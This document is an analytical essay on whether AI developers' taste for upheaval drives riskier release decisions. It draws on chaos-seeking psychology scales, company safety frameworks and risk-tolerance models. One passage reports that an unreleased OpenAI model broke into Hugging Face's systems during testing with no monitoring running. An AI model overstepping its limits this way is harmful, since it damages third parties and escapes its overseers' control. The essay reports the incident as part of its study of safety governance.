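# Disruption-seeking motives among AI developers and their effect on safety decisions

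## What the claim says and how AI companies make safety decisions

Disruption-seeking means valuing the upheaval of existing institutions or ways of life for its own sake. Critics of the artificial intelligence industry attribute this motive to some of its founders, researchers and funders, and argue that it leads them to release AI systems sooner and accept more danger than they otherwise would. The critics mainly accuse people at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on how developers build, test and restrain their systems. If he is right, developers' motives matter because they can influence those choices.

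The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, some leaders release systems early because they want upheaval, and would otherwise have tested them for longer or held them back. In the weak form, leaders want a good product and a successful company, as most executives do, but a liking for change inclines them toward release when the arguments for release and delay are nearly even.

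A hypothetical example shows how much the two forms differ. Suppose a chief executive values the gain from a release at 10 units and the harm if it goes wrong at 1,000. The release is worth it to the executive as long as the chance of harm is below 1%. This limit is the executive's risk tolerance, the highest chance of a bad outcome that a person or company will accept for a given gain. In the weak form, the executive also values upheaval itself, at 1 unit. The limit rises to 1.1%, which changes only the few decisions where the estimated chance of harm is between 1% and 1.1%. If the executive values upheaval at 40 units instead, the limit rises to 5%, and the executive will release many systems they would otherwise have held back.

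Even over many releases, a slight taste for upheaval would add little to the danger an executive would have accepted anyway. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, predicts that AI companies will face a number of high-risk decisions as their systems improve, and will gamble each time on whether a system has become dangerous. If an executive accepts a 1% risk of disaster per release, and each of twenty releases carries that full risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 18%. Accepting 1.1% raises it to 20%, and accepting 5% raises it to 64%. The accusation is therefore alarming only in its strong form. Saunders's own limit is far stricter than 1%. He suggests that a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first atomic bomb test, before which physicists had asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

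### Four motives that look alike from outside

A developer may rush a release because they want destruction, enjoy risk and novelty, believe upheaval brings progress, or simply tolerate danger. The launch looks the same to outsiders in each case, so telling the motives apart requires asking what the developer would do if circumstances changed.

Someone with a wish to destroy wants the existing order to fall, whatever replaces it. The damage is part of the attraction, so a forecast that a new system will wreck an industry makes the system more appealing to them. Psychologists measure a similar desire with a survey scale called Need for Chaos. Enjoyment of risk and novelty, which psychologists call sensation seeking, is a different motive. Sensation seekers are excited by high stakes and being first, and might get the same thrill from a dangerous sport. Their motive counts as disruption-seeking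 only when the upheaval itself excites them.

People who want upheaval because they believe it brings progress would accept the same progress from quiet reform. They think old institutions stand in the way of cures or wealth. Amodei's account of his own career similarly puts the benefits first. He says he trained as a biologist in the hope of treating major diseases, including some that had affected his family, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work most. A chief executive has reasons to describe himself favorably, so the account needs support from his conduct. People who merely tolerate danger are not drawn to upheaval. They want money, a career or a lead over rivals, and they either accept the danger to get it or give the danger little thought.

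Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, similarly distinguish between developers who grow careless under competitive pressure, operators who misjudge the danger, and others who decide that an economic or malicious gain is worth the risk. They also mention people who would like superintelligent machines to replace humanity. This view, successionism, is the hardest to classify. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun recalled a man at a conference workshop who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after advanced AI arrived. He thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving. That is a belief about which future would be better, so it is not strictly disruption-seeking, though it could be more dangerous to everyone else. Sun does not think the view is common inside the AI companies.

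Most of the researchers Sun met had mixed motives. They were optimistic about what AI could do for humanity and convinced that it was coming anyway, and some wanted to secure their own place before a "permanent underclass" formed. With motives this mixed, whether these researchers would have decided differently without a desire for disruption matters much more than whether they had one.

### Disruption as a business ideal

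People in technology often praise disruption, but this is poor evidence of any of these motives because the word has a long and mostly respectable history in business. The economist Joseph Schumpeter popularized the phrase "creative destruction" in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) to describe how new products, methods and forms of organization keep displacing old ones from within a capitalist economy. In his account, the destruction follows from the creation, and he did not recommend destruction as a goal.

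The word "disruption" long referred to earthquakes and bad news. In May 1992 the advertising executive Jean-Marie Dru gave it a favorable sense in full-page newspaper advertisements that promoted overturning market conventions as a marketing method. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School then defined the term much more narrowly in a 1995 article and in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Under his definition, a disruptive innovation creates a new market or enters an existing one at the bottom, with a product that the leading firms' customers do not want, and improves until it displaces those firms. The cheap mass-produced car qualifies, but the first automobiles do not, because they were expensive luxuries that did not affect the trade in horse-drawn vehicles. The definition does not concern danger to the public. Much of Christensen's advice was also defensive. He recommended that large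 companies set up small, nimble divisions so that newcomers would not overtake them.

Facebook's motto "Move fast and break things" expressed a tolerance for damage in exchange for speed, although it sounds closer to a love of destruction. Mark Zuckerberg told prospective shareholders in 2012 that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. What broke was mostly software, as a side effect of working fast. In 2014 Zuckerberg changed the motto to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", saying that stopping to fix bugs had been slowing the company down. The new motto still accepted some damage for the sake of speed.

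AI startups have since adopted blunter slogans. Sun told Qureshi that being a "doomer", someone who fears catastrophe and wants to slow down, carries the lowest status in Silicon Valley, while building something disruptive carries high status. Her examples are Mechanize, which says it aims to automate all human labor, and Cluely, whose tagline is "Cheat on everything". If Sun is right, founders have a reason to talk this way whether or not they mean it, so the slogans are better evidence of what the people around them admire than of what the founders want.

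### Who decides, and what they decide

A safety decision is a choice about how long to test an AI system, whether and how to release it, what limits to put on it, or whether to pause. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are rules for what precautions to take against different dangers. Revising a framework changes many later decisions.

OpenAI faced all of these choices over a single model, Astra, in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. It expanded testing and suspended internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and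 reward) on its latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. New monitoring increased the computing required for the work it covered by about 20%. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from December 2023.

The large run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had indeed reached the critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. Astra came out that week. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over how fast the company could safely go.

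At OpenAI, the chief executive has formal authority over such choices. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive also approves changes to the rules that bind the chief executive, subject to reversal by the board.

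Some of those rules are firm. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a model at the critical level needs safeguards even during development. But OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable chance of such harm. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the chief executive judges what is sufficient. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, sets a lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. It rules out release when the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but doesn't give a number for those either, and it refers back to the earlier framework for the details of who decides. If a leader's taste for disruption affects safety decisions, these unquantified judgments are a likely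 place for it to do so.

Anthropic has different checks, including a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, says the trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports that give its reasoning on whether a model's benefits justify its dangers. The company declines to promise to follow its own industry-wide recommendations if others do not, because if one developer stopped alone, the least careful companies might set the pace of development.

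Both companies allow rivals' actions to affect their safety decisions, but they differ in who must approve and when. When Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the danger that its model adds to what already exists, both the board and the trust must approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards after confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without similar ones. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. The chief executive makes that decision, and the board can overturn it afterward. An impulsive leader would therefore face a check before the decision at Anthropic, but mostly after it at OpenAI.

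Investors have no vote on a release under either company's framework. They influence decisions earlier and less directly, through the founders they fund, the directors they help appoint and the growth they expect.

### From motive to decision

The claim that AI developers' desire for disruption leads to dangerous releases depends on four causal links, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Creeds and investors favor people who like upheaval. Support would come from texts whose writers prize upheaval beyond its benefits, and from funding records in which investors prefer such founders to equally able ones. Effective accelerationism, a movement begun in 2022 to push technology forward as fast as possible, is the creed that critics name most often.
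2. AI companies end up with more of these people than other employers do. Only surveys that compare AI developers with similar engineers elsewhere could settle this. Sun suspects that the "doomer" label steers young people away from careful work, though she finds technical safety research better insulated. Her off-the-record conversations suggest what to measure; they cannot supply a percentage.
3. The leader's taste shapes the company. Upper-echelons theory, a body of management research, holds that a company's choices reflect the personalities and values of its top managers. Support would come from companies that change their conduct when the leader changes. It also has to be clear that the leader had managerial discretion, the freedom to act without being overruled by owners, directors, staff or law.
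4. The taste changes a particular safety decision. Here the evidence is the record of the decision itself: the test results, the advice of the safety staff, the options on the table and the reasons the leader gave at the time.

A claim about one named founder leans mainly on the last two links. A claim about the industry needs all four.

An early release doesn't establish that a company's leader wants upheaval, though critics are often tempted to infer this without checking the record. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that outside experts put the chance of harm from a release at 3% and the company goes ahead. An executive who values upheaval at 20 units would make that decision. So would an executive who places no value on upheaval but either values the gain at 30 units, puts the chance of harm at 0.5%, or counts only 300 units of harm because a rival would cause the rest anyway.

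One real example is the incident that preceded OpenAI's pause, in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. That explanation is convenient for OpenAI, but a misjudged risk would explain the lapse as well as a darker motive would, and the lapse alone is not enough to tell which was the cause.

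Pauses are no easier to interpret. On August 14, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Inferring character from these decisions would mean concluding that the leaders of both companies changed character in August and changed back by the end of November. OpenAI's circumstances explain its pause more simply. The company had a new model with alarming test results and, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two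 weeks* (2026) notes, a written commitment to pause at exactly that threshold.

Better evidence comes from situations in which the motives would lead to different decisions. A leader who hurries because of rivals should slow down when the rivals do. A leader who believes in the benefits should accept a delay that makes those benefits more likely. A leader who wants upheaval should resist limits even when every competitor has accepted the same ones, and should pick the more disruptive of two equally profitable products. Companies rarely face choices that separate the motives this clearly, and they publish internal records of those choices even less often. Lawsuits are the main exception, because they bring out sworn testimony and messages that people wrote before they knew how the decision would turn out.

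## How psychologists measure a wish for upheaval

Psychologists use questionnaires to ask people directly whether they want upheaval. The two most relevant are the Need for Chaos scale and the sensation seeking scale.

### The Need for Chaos scale

To build the scale in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) tested 11 statements on 1,004 American adults and kept the seven that best measured a single attitude. One reads "I think society should be burned to the ground", and another "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". The other five are about tearing down social institutions and starting over, letting political institutions burn, enjoying natural disasters abroad, imagining a disaster that kills most of humanity, and needing chaos to avoid boredom.

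Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers average the answers and often convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1. The average in that first survey was 0.17, or about 2 on the original scale, so the typical American firmly rejects these statements.

Petersen and colleagues think people with certain personalities develop a need for chaos in certain circumstances. They regard it as changeable, not as a fixed personality trait. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, retested 681 people after about three weeks and found a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of scores. Scores were therefore fairly stable over that period, but a founder's score in one year would be an uncertain guide to that founder's score several years later.

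### People who want destruction and people who want to rebuild

Someone who wants corrupt institutions replaced and someone who enjoys destruction may both have a higher average score than most people, but for different reasons. Latent profile analysis is a statistical method for separating them. It groups respondents with similar patterns of answers across all seven statements, and estimates each group's typical answers and how likely each respondent is to belong to it.

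Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021), in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, applied the method to 12,250 people. They surveyed 5,000 Americans and 5,105 Britons in December 2018, and just over 1,000 people each in Canada and Australia the following month. Dividing respondents into four groups fitted the answers best. The last two columns of the table below give each group's average answer, on a scale of 1 to 7, to one statement about replacing institutions and one about pure destruction.

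| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia | Tear down institutions and start over | Feel like destroying beautiful things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 2.26 | 1.07 |
| Rebuilders | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% | 4.34 | 1.29 |
| Medium chaos | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 3.92 | 4.14 |
| High chaos | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 5.69 | 6.57 |

The rebuilders are open to tearing institutions down, though only mildly on average (4.34, where 4 is neutral), and have almost no interest in destroying beautiful things. People in the high-chaos group agree with nearly every statement, and most strongly with the one about destroying beautiful things. This group comes closest to disruption-seeking. A founder who wants to sweep away a slow medical regulator to speed up cures would have more in common with the rebuilders.

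However, the two attitudes often occur together. In a study of 817 German speakers, Bertrams and Krispenz found that enjoying destruction and seeking chaos in order to rebuild were separate attitudes but had a correlation of 0.64. A person who talks only about rebuilding may therefore also enjoy destruction, and a researcher would need answers to both sets of statements to find out.

The high-chaos group may also be smaller than the table suggests. Agreeing with any of the seven statements raises the score, so a careless respondent who agrees with everything looks like an extreme chaos-seeker. Arceneaux and colleagues found signs of this problem in the medium group, whose American and British members tended to admit that they did not always take surveys seriously. Bertrams and Krispenz removed people who failed an attention check or said they had not answered seriously. None of the remaining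 respondents averaged more than 5.29, whereas the high-chaos group averages about 6. If that group had made up 5% of their respondents, it would have had about 40 members. Careless answers are a plausible explanation for part of the difference, though German speakers on a paid survey site may also be less destructive than Americans.

### What a high score predicts

Petersen and colleagues ran eight surveys of 10,921 Americans between 2018 and 2022. In several of them, respondents read damaging rumors about Democratic and Republican politicians and said whether they might share them. Ordinary partisans favored rumors about the other party, while people with a high need for chaos were willing to share rumors about both. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on need for chaos, a typical difference between respondents, rated their intention to share about 10 points higher on a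 100-point scale.

High scorers said they shared the rumors to mobilize people against groups they disliked and to amuse their friends; they did not say they shared them because they were true. They also expressed more willingness to use violence for a political cause. Nearly all of this evidence is what people say they would do. One exception is a game that Petersen and colleagues ran for real money, in which high scorers more often chose an aggressive move over a yielding one.

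People who desire chaos are not reckless in every situation. In *Mindset to gain?*, Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) asked 2,704 American adults, and then another 3,002, to choose between two budget deals affecting 6 million jobs. One would certainly save 2 million jobs. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 6 million and would otherwise save none. Half the respondents read the same choice described in terms of jobs lost. Most people took the safe deal when they read about jobs saved and the gamble when they read about jobs lost. The highest scorers on Need for Chaos did the opposite, and were about 20 percentage points less likely to gamble when they read about losses.

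Someone who only wanted destruction should have chosen the gamble under both descriptions, since it would probably save no jobs. The choice was hypothetical, and only a small share of respondents scored high enough to show the reversal. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that a chaos-seeking executive would ignore every warning. The executive's response might depend on whether safety staff described what a delay could protect or what a release could put at risk.

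A University of Delaware survey, which Dannagal Young and Kevin Arceneaux reported in Asia Times, is more closely connected to the AI industry because it measured trust in Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. YouGov questioned 1,600 Americans between February 27 and March 5, 2025, using four of the seven statements. Fewer than 20% agreed with any single statement. People with higher scores had more trust in Musk, President Trump and the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Musk then advised. This held after the researchers accounted for party, ideology, race, gender and education.

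The survey shows who trusted Musk when he was known for mass firings of government workers, but it did not measure his own wishes. A leader who doesn't want chaos can attract people who do, just as a politician who isn't frightened can attract frightened voters by promising order.

### Lost status as a cause, and whether it fits rich founders

Petersen and colleagues explain the need for chaos as a strategy for gaining status. Some people feel entitled to a high position and are willing to take risks to get it. When they also feel that society has rejected them, they may decide that overturning the hierarchy offers better prospects than climbing it. In one of the surveys, people who readily took risks for status scored higher on the need for chaos, and so did lonely people. The two together predicted more than either did separately.

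Another survey, of 1,006 white and 1,157 Black Americans, tested which kind of disappointment best predicts a wish for upheaval. The strongest predictor was the feeling that someone was taking away one's own deserved place in society. Feeling held back from a better place was a weaker predictor, and worry about the position of one's group did not predict higher scores overall. The effects were small, with a typical difference in worry about personal loss corresponding to a difference of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale.

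This explanation seems to fit billionaires poorly. Petersen and colleagues asked people to place themselves on a ladder representing society, and those who chose a place near the top scored lower on desire for chaos. Among people who placed themselves at the top, the link between taking risks for status and wanting chaos disappeared. Founders of leading AI companies have money, fame and access to heads of government, so they have little to gain from upending the social order.

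The case in favor rests on the idea that people can feel they are losing status when they are not. Petersen and colleagues note that inequality sharpens competition at every level, so even well-off people may feel that others are passing them. A founder worth $1 billion may compare himself with a rival worth $100 billion, or resent a regulator who can overrule him. Kevin Arceneaux offered survey evidence in an interview for Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* (2025). He and a Princeton colleague had surveyed 500 Americans a week from late July 2024 until the presidential inauguration. People who felt low in status scored high, as expected, but so did people who believed their status was high. Arceneaux suggested that the second group feared losing its advantages, and that this might help explain rich men such as Musk and Trump.

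The suggestion is tentative because Arceneaux had not yet published the data, and they come from members of the public who feel important, few of whom run large companies. His explanation also raises a problem for the accusation against AI developers. A person who wants to keep an advantage should support upheaval that hurts rivals and oppose upheaval that threatens the advantage. Such a person wants chaos only as a way to keep status, which is not disruption-seeking in the strict sense.

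Other studies have found little relationship between status and Need for Chaos. Fitz and colleagues found no significant link with income or perceived social status, and Bertrams and Krispenz found correlations of only about -0.1 with perceived status. If those results are right, wealth doesn't make founders less likely to desire chaos, but the theory gives no particular reason to suspect that they do.

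Personality is a better reason to doubt that many founders are chaos-seekers. High scorers reported less self-control in the German study, with a correlation of -0.27, and were less conscientious in the American ones. They also did worse on numeracy tests. Building an AI company takes years of sustained technical work, which should filter out many such people. But the correlations are modest, so many exceptions are possible, and the accusation is mostly about a few unusual people.

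### Sensation seeking

The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman defined sensation seeking as a search for varied, new, complex and intense experiences, together with a "willingness to take physical, social, legal, and financial risks" to have them, according to *Testing the Associations Between Adult Playfulness and Sensation Seeking*. Zuckerman's scale runs from 0 to 40. In the standard version, four parts contribute up to ten points each:

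- Thrill and adventure seeking is a liking for speed and danger.
- Experience seeking is a liking for travel, unusual ways of life and new mental experiences.
- Disinhibition is a liking for wild parties and casual sex.
- Boredom susceptibility is a dislike of routine and repetition.

The parts of sensation seeking predict different behavior. *Why Do We Take Risks?* connects thrill seeking with risky driving and sport, experience seeking with risky drug use, and disinhibition with breaking rules and social norms. Safety decisions often involve following a rule when it is inconvenient, so disinhibition may matter more than thrill seeking in a chief executive.

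High sensation seekers also release less of the stress hormone cortisol in chaotic situations and find them less stressful, according to an interviewee in the Association for Psychological Science's *First Person*. They may be comfortable in a company that is always in crisis, and may not notice that their colleagues are uncomfortable.

Suppose an engineer named Maya climbs mountains, moves to a new country every few years and hates repetitive work. She scores 10 for thrill seeking, 9 for experience seeking, 6 for disinhibition and 8 for boredom susceptibility, a total of 33 out of 40. On the Need for Chaos scale, she strongly disagrees with six of the seven statements, scoring 1 on each. She gives a 5 to the statement about needing chaos to avoid boredom, because it fits how she spends her weekends. Her average is 11 divided by 7, or about 1.6, below the American average of about 2. Maya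 might hurry a launch for the excitement of being first, but she would not be disappointed if society carried on as before.

The two tendencies probably overlap somewhat in the general population. Fitz and colleagues found that people with a higher need for chaos were also more tolerant of risk in general. A researcher trying to identify Maya's motive would have to give her both scales, since either one alone could be misleading.

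### No scores for AI developers

No researcher appears to have published Need for Chaos or sensation seeking scores for AI developers, technology founders or supporters of faster AI. This is the largest gap in the direct evidence. Psychologists have measured sensation seeking in business owners generally, but those studies do not show whether AI developers differ from other engineers, or whether their leaders differ from other executives.

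The closest evidence on supporters of AI comes from *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), an ongoing survey that had reached 8,551 American adults by the end of May 2026. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and their support for further AI development on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of risk willingness was associated with about 0.2 points more support, which adds up to a large difference of about 2 points between the most and least willing. But this result is about general willingness to take risks, which a person can have without wanting upheaval.

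Jones also found that people who think most others can be trusted were more supportive of AI development than people who prefer to be careful around others. In the Delaware survey, people with a high need for chaos had less trust in other people. Together, these findings suggest that public enthusiasm for AI does not come mainly from chaos-seekers, but the evidence is weak because the two surveys asked different questions and neither focused on people who work in the industry.

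The closest study of founders is *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, which used data on 21,187 startups. It found that founders differ from the general population in several respects, and that successful founders stand out for a love of variety, novelty and starting new things. That resembles experience seeking, but the study did not use Zuckerman's scale or ask about destruction. There is even less research on engineers. *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer* (2023) reports no known earlier work connecting personality with risk-taking in software engineering. Management researchers have looked for indirect signs, such as whether a chief executive flies aircraft. Surveys of AI researchers ask mainly for their opinions about AI.

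A useful study would give both scales anonymously to AI developers and to engineers of similar age, sex and education at other companies. Matching matters because men and younger people score higher on Need for Chaos. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that a male American graduate of the millennial generation, with an average personality, has an 87% chance of being in the low-chaos group and a 4% chance of being in the high-chaos group. If the true high-chaos share among AI developers were 8%, twice that estimate, a researcher would need roughly 550 developers and 550 other engineers to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

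Measuring the leaders would be much harder because there are only a handful of them and the statements are so blunt that any executive would see what a high score implied. Even an honest low score would not rule out a wish for upheaval. None of the seven statements mentions technology, so someone might look forward to AI overturning the job market, schools and governments and still disagree that society should burn.

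## How a taste for disruption changes the risk a person will accept

A one-line model generalizes the earlier example of a chief executive weighing a release. It gives the highest risk a person will accept for any combination of motives.

Let p be the chance that a release ends in disaster, B the gain if all goes well, and L the loss if it does not. Let D be the value the person places on the upheaval itself, which comes either way. The person goes ahead when

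(1 − p)B + D > pL

Collecting the terms in p gives B + D > p(B + L), so the highest acceptable risk is

(B + D) / (B + L)

Suppose the gain is 1 and the loss is 99. A person who places no value on upheaval accepts up to a 1% risk of disaster. A person who values it at 4 accepts up to 5%, and each further unit adds another percentage point. At a value of 99, the limit reaches 100%, so the person would go ahead even if disaster were certain.

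Some people might value upheaval only if they survive to enjoy it. For them, D is part of the gain, and the limit becomes (B + D) / (B + D + L). With D = 4 that is 4.8%, hardly different from 5%. The two attitudes lead to clearly different limits only when the taste for upheaval is extreme. At D = 99, the person who wants to survive accepts a risk of up to 50%. An observer therefore couldn't tell from ordinary release decisions which attitude a leader had.

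### One decision, several motives

A person can accept up to a 5% chance of disaster without having any taste for upheaval. In the table below, five executives consider a system with a 4% chance of causing disaster. Four release it, and only one of those four values upheaval.

| Executive | Gain (B) | Loss (L) | Upheaval (D) | Highest acceptable risk | Own estimate of the risk | Releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
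| Cautious | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1% | 4% | No |
| Wants upheaval | 1 | 99 | 4 | 5% | 4% | Yes |
| Expects a larger gain | 5.2 | 99 | 0 | 5% | 4% | Yes |
| Counts a smaller loss | 1 | 19 | 0 | 5% | 4% | Yes |
| Doubts the danger | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1% | 0.8% | Yes |

An executive could judge the loss from an AI disaster to be smaller for several reasons. They might think only of their own life, expect a rival to cause the same harm anyway, or regard AI as an acceptable successor to humanity.

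Mixed motives make it even harder to tell from a release what an executive wanted. An executive with B = 2, L = 58 and D = 1 also has a limit of 5%. Without the taste for upheaval, the limit would be 3.3% and the executive would hold the system back, so even a minor motive can change the decision when the risk is close to the limit.

A choice between two equally profitable products would be more informative. If both could cause the same loss, the executive with D = 4 would choose the disruptive one even if it were up to 4 percentage points more likely to cause that loss. The other four executives would choose whichever product they thought was safer.

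### Aaronson's Faust parameter

People who work on AI often publish their estimates of p, but they rarely state the highest p they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson stated his in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Since B / (B + L) equals 2% when L is 49 times B, he valued the answers at up to about one forty-ninth of what humanity would lose.

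In March 2023, Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the 2% was the risk he would accept, though some readers had taken it for a forecast. He then forecast a chance of about 2% as well that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. That December, he joked in *On being wrong about AI* that he had reached his forecast by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his friends most worried about AI might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might.

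His stated motive was largely "curiosity and wonder". That belongs in B, because he said he would not want the answers if everyone died immediately afterward. Two other remarks are harder to classify. He wrote that an AI capable of destroying the world would at some earlier point be "really damned impressive", which gives the spectacle some value even if the outcome is bad, although he added that impressive does not mean good. He also wrote that if humanity faced a losing war against a godlike AI, "I don't yet know whether I'm on the humans' side or the alien's". Someone who took the alien's side would assign a smaller value to L. But neither remark expresses a wish for upheaval, and he concluded that AI research should proceed "with extreme caution".

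Aaronson also argued that caution can do harm. Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world, but in his account they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead.

The blogger Scott Alexander agreed about nuclear power in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, but thought AI was a different kind of bet. He imagined a gambler with $1,000 who can guess a coin flip correctly 75% of the time, at double or nothing. Staking everything on every flip gives the highest average winnings, about $7,600 after five flips, but also a 76% chance of losing it all. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets, the gambler should stake only half each time. A reactor accident destroys a small part of what society has, and society can carry on, but building a technology that could kill everyone is like staking the full $1,000.

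Alexander calculated that if humanity developed ten technologies like AI, each with a 50% chance of going well, it would have a 1-in-1,024 chance of surviving them all. At Aaronson's 2% risk for each technology, that chance would be 82%.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, similarly warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. At 2% per release, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 releases. This warning applies more to a chief executive who uses Aaronson's 2% for each release than to Aaronson, who gave it as the total risk he would accept for all the answers together. To keep the total risk within 2% over 35 equally dangerous releases, developers would have to limit the risk from each one to about 0.06%.

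Häggström does not state his own limit, but he puts the current risk at 10% or more. If he is right, going ahead is unacceptable even by Aaronson's standard. He also cites a 2023 interview in which Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. If L is 99, a developer who places no value on upheaval would need a gain of 11 to 33 to accept those odds. A developer who expects rivals to build the same thing anyway would need a much smaller gain.

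### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) used standard economic assumptions to calculate how much risk from AI is acceptable. (He is not the Jones who surveyed Americans about their support for AI.) In his model, AI makes people richer but may kill everyone. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, a rate economists write as γ (gamma). When someone's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. If γ is above 1, even infinite wealth has only a finite value.

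In the simplest version, AI produces growth of 10% a year with a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore an expected loss of about 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to run the AI. As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption. They should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

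If γ is 1, reaching that point takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss exceeds the gain from the start, and they should not run the AI at all. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up" and uses them to illustrate the tradeoff.

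In a second version, all the danger comes at once, as it would with a single release. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting under different assumptions about what AI would bring.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
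|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

These limits have the form B / (B + L), where L is the value of carrying on without AI and B is what AI would add to it. When γ is 2 and AI only speeds up growth, B is 5.1 for L = 99. Someone with these quite ordinary preferences would accept almost exactly the same risk as the executive who values upheaval at 4.

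Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and at γ = 2 the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that fewer ordinary deaths directly offset the danger of extinction, while extra consumption quickly loses its value.

The model also implies that wealthy founders should be more cautious than other people. At γ = 2, an average American should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes ten times as much should accept only about 0.14%, because extra luxuries add little and they have more to lose. A desire to consume more is therefore a poor explanation for why a billionaire would accept a high risk of extinction. Better explanations would be hope of a much longer life, doubt about the danger, an unusually low γ, or a taste for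 upheaval.

Jones leaves out the possibility that safety research could lower the risk while people wait. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the limits on acceptable risk. In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a commenter objected that the paper omits the real arguments against extinction and so "massively overvalues" options that risk it.

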